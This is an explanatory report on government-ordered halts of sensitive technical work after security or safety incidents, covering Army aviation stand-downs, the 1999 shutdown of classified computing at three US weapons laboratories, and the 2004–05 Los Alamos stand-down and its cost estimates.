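# Government-ordered halts of sensitive technical work after security incidents

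## What a stand-down is and how to judge one

At the end of April 2023, after a run of deadly accidents, the US Army grounded all its aviators except those flying critical missions. The Washington Times (2023) reported that each of them had to complete a 24-hour stand-down in the first five days of May to review maintenance, training, crew selection and how commanders approve risky flights.

Governments also halt other kinds of sensitive work after a lost disk, a break-in, a leak or a hack. Someone with the authority stops the work, someone examines what went wrong, and the work restarts once certain conditions are met. A halt, broadly, is any temporary stop of work, whatever its legal form. A stand-down is the US government's term for a halt in which staff stop their normal work to review safety or security. The US Navy describes it as "a leadership tool" for finding the risks in a unit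 and acting on them, in Navy NewsStand's *Naval Aviation Conducts Stand Down to Focus on Safety* (2006).

Under a permanent ban, unlike a halt, nobody plans for the work to resume. When a regulator revokes a licence, the holder must apply for a new one, whereas a halted operator usually keeps its licence but has to meet conditions. A moratorium may be temporary, but if no incident prompted it, there is no event to investigate or specific defect to repair, so its end depends on a date or on a change of mind about the risk. The "stand-up" that the Army ordered in April 2024, when accidents rose again, was not a halt. The U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on Aviation safety stand-up* (2024) describes it as about four to six hours of targeted training while units continued to fly.

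### The five parts of a halt

Any halt has a trigger, an authority, a scope, a review and restart conditions.

The trigger is the incident or cluster of incidents that prompts the order. In October 2020, a Navy fighter crashed in California, and three days later a training aircraft crashed in Alabama, killing both crew members. The U.S. Navy then ordered its non-deployed aviation units to stand down. The trigger determines what the later review has to explain.

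Authority means the legal power behind the order and the person who uses it. Scope means the sites, activities, people or machines that the halt covers. A halt nearly always has exceptions, which allow named activities to continue, usually under extra supervision. Squadrons at sea and critical missions, for example, carry on. Officials exempt the work they most need to continue, which is often also the work that could do the most damage, so a halt can cover nearly everybody in an organisation and still leave its most dangerous work running.

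Reviews range from a day of self-examination by the unit concerned to an inspection by outsiders with veto power. Restart conditions, which set out what must be shown, and to whom, before work resumes, vary just as much. The Army's aviators had to complete a programme of review. The US Department of Energy asks more of a nuclear facility that has shut down, requiring an operational readiness review to demonstrate that restarting is safe. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, describes that rule and gives examples of how long such halts last. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center stopped operations in October 2004 after an electrical arc injured a contract employee, and resumed in March 2005. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stopped programme work in its plutonium building in January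 2005 over safety deficiencies, and federal officials approved a reduced set of activities in October. This was a staged restart, in which work resumes in steps, ideally with the least risky first.

### Who can order one

The simplest route is for a commander or minister to order government staff to stop work. The order does not depend on a contract or licence.

Much sensitive American work, however, takes place in laboratories that the government owns but a university or company runs. The scientists there are not government employees, so the power to stop them has to come from the contract. The Department of Energy's standard safety clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2024), gives that power to the contracting officer, the official who can bind the government in a contract. That officer may stop work in whole or in part if the contractor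 fails to resolve a breach of the rules, or if its conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger. The same officer decides when work resumes, and the contractor cannot claim extra time or an extra fee. The clause covers the environment, safety and health. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* allows any department employee to stop work there in the face of imminent danger, but only the contracting officer may stop it for other reasons, which would include most security lapses. The general federal rules are more generous to contractors in at least one respect. Under *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, a builder or architect whom the government suspends for an unreasonable time may claim the added cost, but no profit on it.

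A regulator's order applies to private operators under a statute, and the operator can usually challenge it in court. In South Africa, for example, Section 54 of the Mine Health and Safety Act lets mine inspectors close a shaft or a whole mine. The University of Cape Town's *The Mine Health and Safety Report* (2018) describes how inspectors used this power at AngloGold Ashanti's Kopanang gold mine after a worker failed to return 43 unused explosive cartridges to their box, at a cost to the company of about R9.5 million a day. The inspectors had banned explosives throughout the mine and all underground hauling, which closed it. AngloGold went to the Labour Court, and the industry's association welcomed the result as a clarification of the limits on inspectors' powers, according to Engineering News' *Enforcement of Section 54 stoppages ‘unclear, inconsistent’*. Nobody disputed that an inspector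 may stop dangerous work, but the parties disagreed about whether a fault in one place justified stopping everything.

A government can use a funding condition to pause a line of research without ordering anyone to stop. The agency that pays for the research withholds the money or makes a pause a term of the grant. This is quick and needs no new law, but a laboratory with private or foreign money can carry on.

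An export control requires a government licence before technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. It normally governs transfers, but it can amount to a halt when a business cannot easily separate its foreign customers or staff from the rest. The June 2026 order against two models from the AI developer Anthropic used export controls.

These routes can make it hard to tell who ordered a halt. At a contractor-run laboratory, the name on the order is often the director's even when federal officials agreed to the halt beforehand, as happened at Los Alamos in 2004. One reason is that the staff work for the director, and the Department of Energy's clause for such laboratories, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), makes the contractor accountable for performing work safely. Another is money. A contracting officer's stop-work order implies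 that the contractor has failed and gives it no right to extra time or fee. If the contractor instead declares the halt as a matter of prudent management, the cost can count as an ordinary expense, which the government reimburses if it is reasonable. GAO found that federal officials at first questioned whether the Los Alamos director had the power to suspend work, then accepted that prudent operation can include doing so. Because a director's signature does not rule out government involvement, the better evidence is who was consulted before the order and who had to approve the restart.

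### Four aims, four tests

People argue about whether a halt worked without agreeing on what it was for. A halt can have at least four aims, and it can achieve one while failing at the rest.

When harm is still going on, the aim of a halt is to stop it. The halt can be judged right away by whether the dangerous activity has physically stopped everywhere it was happening. A halt can achieve this on its first day, and continuing it then adds nothing unless it also serves another purpose.

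Another purpose of a halt is to find out what happened. The halt keeps evidence in place and frees staff to search, and it succeeds if investigators reach an account that the evidence supports, even an embarrassing one. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that investigators at Los Alamos concluded the missing disks had never existed. By this test the halt succeeded, whether or not it was worth the cost.

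If the aim is repair, one should ask whether the defects have been fixed, whether someone other than the people responsible for them has checked, and whether the fixes last. Halts often end before these conditions are met. Los Alamos stopped some work in its plutonium building after two employees were contaminated in August 2003, but had not finished the corrective measures when the far larger halt began eleven months later. There are also some defects that no halt can fix. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) reports that the average Army aviator had about 300 fewer flight hours in 2023 than in 2013. Stopping flights for a day of classroom training does not restore those hours and costs aviators a few more.

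The last aim is to show staff, the public or a legislature that the government takes the problem seriously. This is probably the most common aim of short halts and the one with the weakest evidence. After the Air Force stopped flying for a day in 2018, its chief of staff, General David Goldfein, credited the pause with a renewed focus on the culture of safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First*. In August 1999 every Department of Energy site with a national security mission stopped work for a day of security training. The Department of Energy's *Security in DOE* (2000) claims that the department's 1999 stand-downs improved its practices, but offers no measurement. A fair test would compare what staff do, or at least what they report in a survey, before the halt and a year after it.

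The aims can also conflict. A fast, sweeping halt sends the clearest signal but leaves the least time to work out what needs repair. In 2024, Major General Walter Rugen explained why the Army had not stopped flying a second time. He argued against a "quick trigger" stand-down without focused training and pointed out that the National Guard was only just coming out of a stand-down.

### Why the effect on later incidents is hard to measure

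Whether halts make later incidents less likely is harder to settle than any of these questions, partly because there is seldom a comparison group. When the whole Army stands down, there is no similar army still flying to compare it with. At South African mines in the industry's association, deaths fell by about 44% between 2012 and 2015, while safety stoppages cost R13.63 billion in lost revenue, according to Miningmx's *Section 54s cost SA mines R4.8bn in 2015* (2016). The stoppages may have saved those lives, but the totals don't show whether deaths fell because practice improved, because the industry changed in other ways, or because closed mines had fewer people at work.

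Regression to the mean can also make a stand-down look effective, because an unusually bad spell tends to give way to a more ordinary one even if nobody does anything. Suppose 100 identical air bases each average two serious accidents a year, and the accidents are distributed purely by chance. In a typical year, about five of the bases will have five or more accidents, and those five will average 5.4. If headquarters orders them to stand down and the order has no effect, they will still average two the next year, a fall of 63%. Governments almost always order halts after bad spells, so this bias affects nearly every before-and-after comparison.

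The Army's record shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. The figures below count Class A flight mishaps, which are accidents that kill someone or cost more than $2.5 million. They come from the Army's April 2024 briefing and its later annual assessment. US fiscal years begin in October.

| Period | Class A flight mishaps | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 4 | 0.50 |
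| Fiscal 2023 (stand-down in May 2023) | 9 | 1.08 |
| Fiscal 2024, to 10 April | 12 | 3.22 |
| Fiscal 2024, after the April stand-up | about 3 | 0.86 |

Defense News' *Op tempo, training complexity pose risk to aircrews, per aviation boss* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the head of Army aviation was pleased with the progress since the spring. At the time, the service was entering its worst year since 2007. The table is not enough to conclude that stopping work made flying more dangerous or that training without stopping fixed the problem. The final rate of 0.86 is almost exactly the average of the preceding five years, 0.84, as regression to the mean would predict. It also rests on about three accidents (fifteen in the year minus the twelve by April), and a count of three is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from less than one to nearly nine.

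Seasonal changes in mishap rates can also make a stand-down's effect hard to judge. James (2021), in *Keep Driving Mishaps Down Every Quarter, Not Just the Fourth Quarter*, found that 40% of Army aviation mishaps in fiscal 2015 to 2019 fell between July and September. A stand-down in late September would therefore appear successful by the end of December even if it had no effect. In 2024, the months after April included July to September, so the season, at least, does not explain that year's decline in mishaps.

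After ordering the 2018 pause, Goldfein said that he saw a fairly normal number of accidents in a short time. "It's a time issue, it's not a numbers issue," he said, according to Air Force Times' *After stand-down, Air Force begins scouring data for a solution*. If he was right, the numbers would probably have improved without the pause. Leavitt (2018), testifying to Congress for the Navy, likewise found that ten years of ups and downs in its Class A rate were not statistically significant.

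GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* reports that the services' statisticians said in the 1990s that serious accidents were too rare to show reliably whether safety had improved. Suppose the Army has nine Class A flight mishaps a year and adopts a measure that prevents a quarter of them. By a rough calculation, it would need about 24 years of records before the change and another 24 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

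Minor incidents are more common, but not all of them are reported. A missing disk or a small exposure is easier to conceal than a helicopter crash. At Los Alamos, an employee who went to hospital after inhaling acid fumes in 2005 did not tell management for seven weeks. The count will rise if a halt teaches people to report incidents and fall if it frightens them, so the recorded trend may be the opposite of the real one. The problem is worse for security than for safety, because a successful theft of secrets may never be counted.

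No quantitative study of whether stand-downs reduce later incidents has surfaced, in military aviation or elsewhere. A 2018 Government Accountability Office study of military aviation mishaps did not discuss safety pauses, as Audacy's *How safety pauses help reduce aviation training deaths* (2020) noted. The GAO study also found that the Department of Defense did not collect its mishap data in a standard form. The closest available study is *Carrier air wing mishap reduction using a human factors classification system*, which examines the Navy's centre for advanced air combat training. After a spike in Class A mishaps there in 1998, the centre reviewed its past accidents, sorted them by type of human error and adopted a broad plan for managing risk. The paper compares mishap rates in the ten years before and after the plan, using Poisson regression, a standard method for rates of rare events.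 The rate fell by 27% in the centre and the Fleet combined, and by 21% in the Fleet alone, though the Fleet-only drop was not statistically significant.

Comparing ten years on each side is much better than looking only at the following quarter, and it dilutes the effect of the initial spike. But the comparison was still historical, with no control group, and Oneto (1999), in *Safety Climate Assessment in Naval Reserve Aviation Maintenance Operations*, notes that the naval aviation mishap rate had halved every decade since the 1950s. Some of the 27% may reflect that longer decline. The study also examined a lasting change in how crews planned and flew, so even a firm result would be evidence for the changes that may follow a halt and would reveal little about the value of the halt itself.

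## The 1999 shutdown of classified computers at three US weapons laboratories

On 2 April 1999 the US Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, suspended all classified computing at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and their components. The suspension lasted two weeks. Contractors ran all three laboratories. The University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore, and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary managed Sandia.

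An espionage inquiry led to the order. In 1996 the FBI began investigating whether China had obtained American secrets in the 1980s that helped it make miniaturised warheads. China denied having done so. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. Lee reportedly took charge of updating nuclear weapons software in spring 1997, when the FBI was already investigating him (CBS News, *Classified Computers Shut Down*). The laboratory dismissed him on 8 March 1999. A spokesman said the reason was failures to safeguard classified material (Route Fifty, *Energy secretary orders offices to screen e-mail*, 1999).

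Prosecutors had not charged Lee with a crime when the laboratories shut down their classified computers. In December 1999 the Justice Department indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but did not charge him with espionage. He was jailed without bail until September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count.

The indictment alleged that Lee had moved secret files from the secure part of the Los Alamos computer network to the open part in 1993 and 1994 (Daukantas, 2000, *Energy labs tighten up*). The halt came more than four years too late to stop those alleged transfers, though it could keep anyone else from making more. How easy such transfers had been is disputed. Chris Mechels, a former staff member, said that until 1995 the laboratory kept secret and open files in different partitions of one file system. A laboratory spokesman replied that the two networks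 had always been physically separate.

### Who could switch the computers off, and on again

Richardson gave the order himself, but he named no contract clause or statute when he described it publicly. His legal position may have been weaker than it looked. Eugene Habiger, a retired general who became the department's security director that June, said in October that a contractor was not legally required to comply with a security demand unless the department had a written policy behind it (congressional hearing record, House Committee on Commerce, *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, 2000). He added that the three laboratory directors had always acted at once when he telephoned. All three laboratories complied with the April order.

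Accounts differ slightly on who approved the restart. The Los Alamos director, John Browne, told reporters that he would review his workers' assessments of their own security and decide whether the computers could come back on. Sandia National Laboratories' *Perspectives* (2000) describes a complete review followed by approval from the Energy Department. Richardson said that he lifted the order only once he was satisfied that security was much stronger. Most likely, the directors made the case for restarting and the Secretary decided. The department's independent inspectors did their check after the restart, reporting on Livermore in May and on Los Alamos in August.

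### What changed in the two weeks

The main repair was a set of barriers between classified and unclassified machines. Richardson claimed in *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999) that it was now "impossible" to move data from a classified machine to an unclassified one in the same work area. The barriers addressed the most convenient route for a leak, which was copying a file between two computers in the same office. Staff also put tamper-proof seals over hard drives. An inspector can tell from a broken seal that somebody has opened a machine, but the seal does little to stop a person who is willing to break it and leave. Neither measure prevented an employee from walking out with a printout or a portable disk.

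"Impossible" was also too strong, because in October Habiger said a programme was still under way to make removable disks physically incompatible between neighbouring classified and unclassified machines. In January 2000 the Department of Energy still listed that programme as unfinished, along with "totally restricting any capability of removing data from a classified system".

The laboratories needed a different control for legitimate transfers, because staff sometimes have to move unclassified files off classified computers, and a secret file mislabelled as unclassified could be moved the same way. The new rules required two people to authorise each transfer. Sandia's version also required a trained classifier to review the material, allowed transfers only at approved points with a log, and put two people with high-level clearances in control. These rules prevented one person from mislabelling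 a file and moving it alone, but two people acting together could still do so, and the check depended on the second person being willing to look at the file's contents.

Tighter need-to-know rules reduced the number of employees who could open a given file, and software monitored for attempts to bypass those rules. These measures helped against employees who were merely curious, but much less against someone whose job required the files, as Lee's reportedly had.

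Richardson also gave the laboratories until the end of April, after the restart, to begin scanning unclassified files and outgoing e-mail for classified content. At Sandia, fewer than one in 10,000 messages from high-risk areas raised concern, all at the "confidential" level, the lowest grade of classification. This could mean that very little was leaking by e-mail, or that the scanner caught only careless senders, since a spy would presumably encrypt a stolen file or avoid e-mail.

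Employees also received extra training in computer security, which many at Sandia called the best they had ever had. Training can reduce mistakes, but the December indictment alleged deliberate copying.

The halt did not cover the unclassified networks, where a secret file that left the classified systems would end up within reach of many more people. About a year before the October hearing, the department's testers had found one or two classified documents on an unclassified system.

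### The stand-downs of June and August

After the April order shut down computers, Richardson also suspended normal work at the three laboratories on 21 and 22 June for what the department called security immersion. Managers at Sandia wrote training plans for their own staff, who discussed the rules and the laboratory's attitude to them. Richardson told senators that when a fusion researcher at one laboratory objected that he did no classified work, the director apparently told him to take part or lose his job. *Time Out* (1999), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, records that Richardson approved of the director's response and called the briefings a success.

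The House Committee on Science reported that 20% of staff at the weapons laboratories had missed the training. Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, called the figure grossly inaccurate for his laboratory, where 93% had attended. Most of the rest were on holiday, and all of them had to make up the session later. Robinson's figures cover only Sandia, not the other two laboratories.

Several employees there reported visits by foreign nationals during which staff had not followed security procedures. Nobody had reported these incidents before, and Robinson attributed the disclosures directly to the stand-down. They are better evidence of the exercise's value than attendance or enthusiasm, because they gave the laboratory specific failures to investigate.

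On 29 July Richardson ordered a third stand-down, across the whole department. It began on 3 August with a day of training at national security sites, and other sites had until the end of the month to hold shorter sessions. The three weapons laboratories were exempt because they had already held theirs, and employees tending experiments they could not safely leave could attend later. The topics had expanded well beyond the leak that prompted the stand-downs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Richardson Orders Department-wide 'Security Stand-Down'* (1999) lists computer hackers, export rules, disgruntled employees, property protection and natural disasters.

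### What Congress heard in October

Glenn Podonsky, who ran the department's independent inspections, told the October hearing that he had rated Los Alamos satisfactory overall, and Livermore and Sandia marginal, the middle of three grades. Classified computer systems were generally well protected from hackers, but all three laboratories fell short on their unclassified networks, chiefly because authorized users had access to too much. Podonsky's team had broken through the firewall of Sandia's unclassified network. At Livermore and Los Alamos, citizens of countries that the department considered sensitive could dial in remotely, including one person from Iran at Los Alamos.

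Podonsky nevertheless thought Los Alamos was now acting faster on security problems. Its managers had long resisted installing an effective firewall and consolidating their stores of classified weapon parts, because both were inconvenient. Podonsky's office had raised the problem with weapon parts in 1994 and found it essentially unchanged in 1997. By October the managers had installed the firewall and cut the storage locations from over 105 to 41. He credited the faster progress to the attention of Richardson and Congress, and said he had not seen such commitment in his 15 years at the department.

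This supports the view that pressure from the top worked, but it is harder to credit the halts in particular because Richardson had also created new security offices and threatened the contractors' fees, and newspapers had been writing about the laboratories all year. Representative Christopher Cox, who had led a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage, compared Congress to Charlie Brown, the cartoon character who keeps trusting Lucy to hold the football. He said that for five years each bad report had brought an earnest promise of decisive action.

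Robinson reported that Sandia had finished 42 of the 46 actions in its information security plan. He also told the House Committee on Commerce that in earlier years Sandia had complied with the department's directives without seriously asking whether its security worked against current threats, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on counts of completed actions.

Money was a bigger obstacle to the remaining work than time. A task force of the laboratories and the department estimated that adequate computer security would cost about $100 million per site, plus $35 million a year to maintain. Sandia had spent $2.6 million on improvements in fiscal 1999. Habiger complained that Congress had given the department a mandate without the funds, while Representative Richard Burr said that budget-writers had sent back a $35 million request because it lacked specifics.

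### Lost time, morale and recruitment

No official at the hearing estimated how much computing time was lost in April. A Los Alamos spokesman said at the time that the shutdown could affect 2,000 employees there. If all of them had been idle for ten working days, they would have lost 20,000 days, or roughly 80 years of one person's work. This is an upper limit for one laboratory, since many of them presumably had other work to do.

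The evidence on morale comes mostly from individual managers. Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, told Daukantas that the stand-downs, low morale, slow clearances and competition from Silicon Valley were hurting recruitment and retention. He had recently lost five people, one of whom had waited 13 months for a clearance and then left for Netscape, the web browser company. Post pointed out that each departure also sent someone who knew secrets into the private sector. David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing directorate, disagreed about the damage. He said the complaints he heard were about a lack of trust, and that people who came to work there understood the restrictions.

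It is difficult to blame the stand-downs for much of this, because Post's list includes problems such as a 13-month wait for a clearance, which has little to do with a two-week shutdown. Staff also seem to have minded the department's plan for polygraph tests much more. An online petition against it drew 466 signatures, and Robinson warned Congress that the tests would drive away good graduates. Sandia claimed in its 2000 brochure that it was still getting the outstanding graduates it had the chance to hire.

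### The missing drives and the easing of the rules

In May 2000, two computer hard drives holding nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos, the only one of the three laboratories that Podonsky had rated satisfactory. According to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000), a brief chronology on a military news site, the emergency response team responsible for the drives began an intensive search after the laboratory reopened from an evacuation on 22 May. The team reported the loss on 31 May, and the FBI came in two days later. Twenty-six employees could enter the vault without an escort.

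The drives later turned up, and Richardson told the Senate there was no evidence of espionage. But the episode exposed a gap in the April measures. A barrier between two computers does not stop someone from carrying away a drive, and Richardson's list of what the laboratories did in those two weeks includes no count of portable media. The drives' contents were also unencrypted. Staff were slow to report the loss, although Habiger had told Congress seven months earlier that new rules required them to report security incidents promptly. The department's "zero tolerance" policy on violations may have made people more inclined to search quietly first. Missing disks later led to the much longer halt at Los Alamos in 2004.

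Richardson responded by requiring encryption for classified drives and guards or alarms on the vaults at all times. Former senator Warren Rudman, chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, was unimpressed. In June 1999, his board had reported severe weaknesses at the laboratories and recommended measures including better controls on high-performance computers. "Never mind hiring four-star generals and putting a bunch of fig leaves up," he said, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*. He blamed infighting in the department and too little attention to his board's findings.

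The department had set out its defence in January 2000, before the drives disappeared. It argued that more than twenty reports over a decade had described the same failings, and that Richardson had finally ended the neglect. He had put one office in charge of security, which almost every part of the department had previously run for itself. The department had trained about 700 system administrators, issued rules on passwords and foreign access, and removed sensitive material from its websites. Its chief information officer, John Gilligan, said the programme dealt with problems much broader than the Lee case.

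Rudman's dismissal of the department's measures as fig leaves is unfair to some of them. Podonsky's inspectors had no obvious reason to flatter the laboratories, and they found real improvements. But the department's case rests largely on the measures it had taken, and the missing drives showed that a laboratory can take many of those measures and still lose track of its secrets.

On 18 January 2001, in his last days in office, Richardson temporarily suspended a series of the new security measures until officials and laboratory managers could meet to review them. The measures included polygraph tests for more than 10,000 employees. "I was concerned with the morale at the labs," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Security at Nuclear Labs Eased in Clinton's Last Days*. The article also lists tighter computer security and limits on access to classified material among the post-1999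 measures, but it doesn't give enough detail to show whether any of the April barriers were removed. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary whose commission had proposed the meeting, said "security people are not talking to scientists".

Richardson suspended some security measures, but he also ordered a task force on the physical protection of nuclear materials at the laboratories, where US troops playing intruders had recently overcome the guards with little trouble. His successor, Spencer Abraham, had not yet decided whether to reinstate the suspended measures.

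## The Los Alamos stand-down of 2004 and 2005

On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory suspended all work except listed critical activities. The last of the stopped work returned to normal on 27 May 2005, more than ten months later. The halt affected plutonium handling, laser experiments, office administration and building sites, whereas the 1999 shutdown had taken classified computers out of use for two weeks. The laboratory had more than 12,000 employees and cost about $2 billion a year to run.

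The University of California still managed Los Alamos under contract, but it now answered to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within the Department of Energy. Congress had created NNSA in 2000 in response to the Wen Ho Lee case and other management failures. NNSA's site office at Los Alamos administered the contract and oversaw the laboratory.

### From two missing disks to a full halt

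The first trigger concerned classified removable electronic media, or CREM, the department's term for disks, removable hard drives and similar items that hold secrets. On 7 July staff taking an inventory could not find two Zip disks. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a January 2008 briefing for Congress, also lists nine items that staff could not account for in November 2003 and another in May 2004. The department concluded that somebody had probably destroyed all ten. Laboratory officials said the July case was worse because employees had disregarded the security procedures and tried to cover up the loss.

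Two safety incidents followed within a week. On 9 July managers stopped most nuclear work at the laboratory's Critical Experiments Facility, where scientists study chain reactions, after discovering a safety violation. On 14 July a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. The researcher in charge had reportedly followed poor safety practices for years.

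On 15 July the director stopped all work with CREM and told NNSA's administrator and the manager of its site office that he intended to stop everything else. He did so the next day. The site manager and NNSA's deputy administrator said they agreed with him, according to GAO's 2005 audit of the halt.

Senior managers also pointed to a worsening trend. The laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental occurrences in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal 2002. That rise is weak evidence of a worsening trend, because two yearly counts would differ by at least this much about one time in five if such events happened independently at a steady rate. The individual accidents were stronger evidence. In March 2004, for example, a mobile crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed workers.

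The site manager, who arrived in April, had discussed a narrower halt with the laboratory, a series of limited stand-downs at individual facilities, but they had not agreed on a plan by July. Fines had not put much pressure on the university. In June 2004 the department assessed a $770,000 penalty because two workers had received radiation doses above the annual limit, but the university was exempt by statute and did not pay.

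The search for the missing disks extended to more than 2,000 safes and vaults, but the disks had never existed. GAO reports that the inventory contained numbers for them and that the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error. The false alarm still exposed a weakness in the inventory, because records that staff can create for nonexistent disks and then falsify are a poor guide to whether a real disk is missing.

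### The order to every site that used CREM

On 23 July, a week after the Los Alamos halt began, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham extended part of it to the rest of the department. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) announced that every site would stop work involving CREM from the following Monday. Abraham said he had no evidence of similar problems elsewhere, so the wider halt was a precaution.

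Before restarting, each site had to train its staff, review its procedures and count every item of CREM that the rules required it to track. It also had to keep those items in approved repositories, where only authorised custodians could hand them out. An independent team had to confirm that the new rules were in effect. Deputy Secretary McSlarrow had to approve every restart personally, along with any exception. (GAO names McSlarrow as the source of the order, probably because he sent the instruction that carried out Abraham's decision.)

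Almost all the other sites resumed work within six weeks, but the last CREM library at Los Alamos did not get permission to open until 27 January 2005. Los Alamos had more to do because it was also gathering its media into new central libraries and waiting for the rest of the laboratory to pass its reviews.

The sites outside Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million. Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, the Y-12 uranium plant and the Pantex weapons assembly plant accounted for about 87% of this. The sites spent the money mainly on counting and registering media, destroying unused items, writing procedures and training people. GAO could not verify the total because most sites had estimated their costs instead of tracking them. Headquarters offices reported no costs, saying the work was minimal or part of their normal duties.

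### Restarting in order of risk

On 17 July managers from the laboratory and the site office met to plan the restart. They divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level based on the harm that an accident or security breach could do to employees, the laboratory or the surrounding community.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Who approved the restart | Share approved to resume |
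|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | The associate director in charge | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | The laboratory director and the site manager | 83% by 25 October 2004, all by 16 December |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Nuclear materials, CREM | The laboratory director and the site manager, plus the Deputy Secretary for CREM | 21% by 25 October 2004, 47% by 16 December, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

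For level 1 work, supervisors met each employee individually to confirm that he or she was committed to the safety and security rules and had done the required reading and training. For levels 2 and 3, the people responsible for an activity first assessed it themselves. A review board of senior laboratory managers and site office officials then checked the assessment and whether staff had dealt with the problems it identified. Level 3 activities also had to pass a separate review of the facility.

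The self-assessments produced 430 concerns that staff had to correct before work could resume and another 3,047 that could wait until afterwards, so the laboratory could restart after fixing about one in eight of the problems it had found. This was reasonable if the sorting was sound, since a minor problem such as a missing label would hardly justify keeping a laboratory closed. But the units that wanted to go back to work did the first sorting, and many of the board's members were managers of the laboratory under review. The site manager was the strongest outside check, because no level 2 or 3 activity could restart without his approval.

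Counting activities makes the restart look faster than it was. By mid-August the laboratory had cleared 89% of its activities, but those posed the least danger. The 18 activities at level 3 included much of the laboratory's core nuclear weapons work.

### The work that never stopped

Managers could exempt an activity from the halt by placing it at "risk level 0". To qualify, the activity had to be critical to the laboratory's mission or necessary to keep the site safe and secure. Exempt activities continued under special NNSA oversight and still had to go through the reviews for their normal risk level.

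The most valuable exception allowed the laboratory to ship a test assembly of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, to France as part of a project to dispose of nuclear materials. Laboratory officials told GAO that stopping the shipment would have delayed the project by several years and added $1 billion to its cost. The officials had an interest in the project, but even half that amount would exceed the highest estimate of the halt's total cost.

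Another exception allowed an employee to stay in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors before the Athens Olympics. Laboratory experts could still travel to Libya and Turkey, and the FBI could still send people for emergency response training, although few staff were free to run it. At the Critical Experiments Facility, workers kept removing weapons-grade material because the department wanted it out of a site that was hard to defend.

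The stand-down exempted some very hazardous work. The laboratory continued explosive tests for weapons programmes, under special federal oversight until May 2005. In April 2005 it carried out a hydrotest, an experiment in which high explosives crush a mock weapon core so that scientists can study how the metal behaves.

The laboratory also sent scientists to work elsewhere, including Sandia, Y-12, the Kansas City Plant and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. At the weapons sites they worked under the host's safety authorisation. Moving the work made sense if the problem was the facilities or procedures at Los Alamos, but the laboratory's own officials believed it was the attitudes of the staff, which the scientists would take with them.

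### Two ways to price a day of stopped work

The laboratory estimated that the halt cost $121 million, while NNSA's finance staff estimated that it cost no more than $370 million. GAO explains the difference with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour and whose staff normally spend 40% of their time on level 1 work, 50% on level 2 and 10% on level 3.

The laboratory calculated a lower daily cost as each level of work resumed, while NNSA counted a unit as fully stopped until all its work had resumed.

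| What has resumed | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Level 1 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| All levels | $0 | $0 |

The gap between the two estimates grows with time. Suppose this unit resumes level 1 work after 20 working days, level 2 after 80 and level 3 after 140. The laboratory's method gives a cost of $200,000 for the first 20 days, $360,000 for the next 60 and $60,000 for the last 60, or $620,000 in total. NNSA's method gives $10,000 for each of the 140 days, or $1.4 million. More than half of that is pay for work the staff had already been allowed to resume.

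NNSA officials knew that their method exaggerated the cost. They used it because the date each unit fully resumed work was on record, while the share of time its staff had spent on each level of work was only a manager's estimate. They described the result as an upper bound, not an accurate estimate.

The laboratory and NNSA also counted overheads differently. The laboratory stopped counting an administrative office's costs once the office reopened, even if the scientists it supported were still idle. NNSA added a full share of those costs to each stopped programme. According to GAO, the laboratory's figure would have been about $155 million if it had included them. Overheads therefore account for $34 million of the $249 million gap. Most of the rest arose because NNSA counted a whole unit as stopped when only part of it was. NNSA also included the exempted level 0 work, which had never stopped.

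### Why neither figure is the true cost

On 30 July 2004, two weeks into the halt, the site manager told the laboratory to track what it was spending. The laboratory used a formula instead of asking employees to record their time. Its chief financial officer argued that proper tracking would need more than 4,000 new accounting codes, and training in how to use them, while everyone was trying to reopen the laboratory.

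In December NNSA asked staff to correct their time records from 1 October onwards. The laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours, cost $1.6 million, and probably be no more accurate than the formula. Its concern about accuracy was reasonable, since employees would have been reconstructing months of work from memory. But the corrections would have cost little more than 1% of the laboratory's own estimate of the halt's cost, and the real mistake was not starting to keep records in July. The laboratory set up the codes in January 2005, when most work had already resumed and there was much less left to measure.

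The laboratory's formula left out some costs, such as the four months or more that the 15 members of the review board spent on the restart. It also relied on managers' guesses about how staff divided their working days. Some scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers or cleared a backlog of easier jobs. If they spent more time than usual on such work, the formula probably understated the cost of the halt, although the papers had some value.

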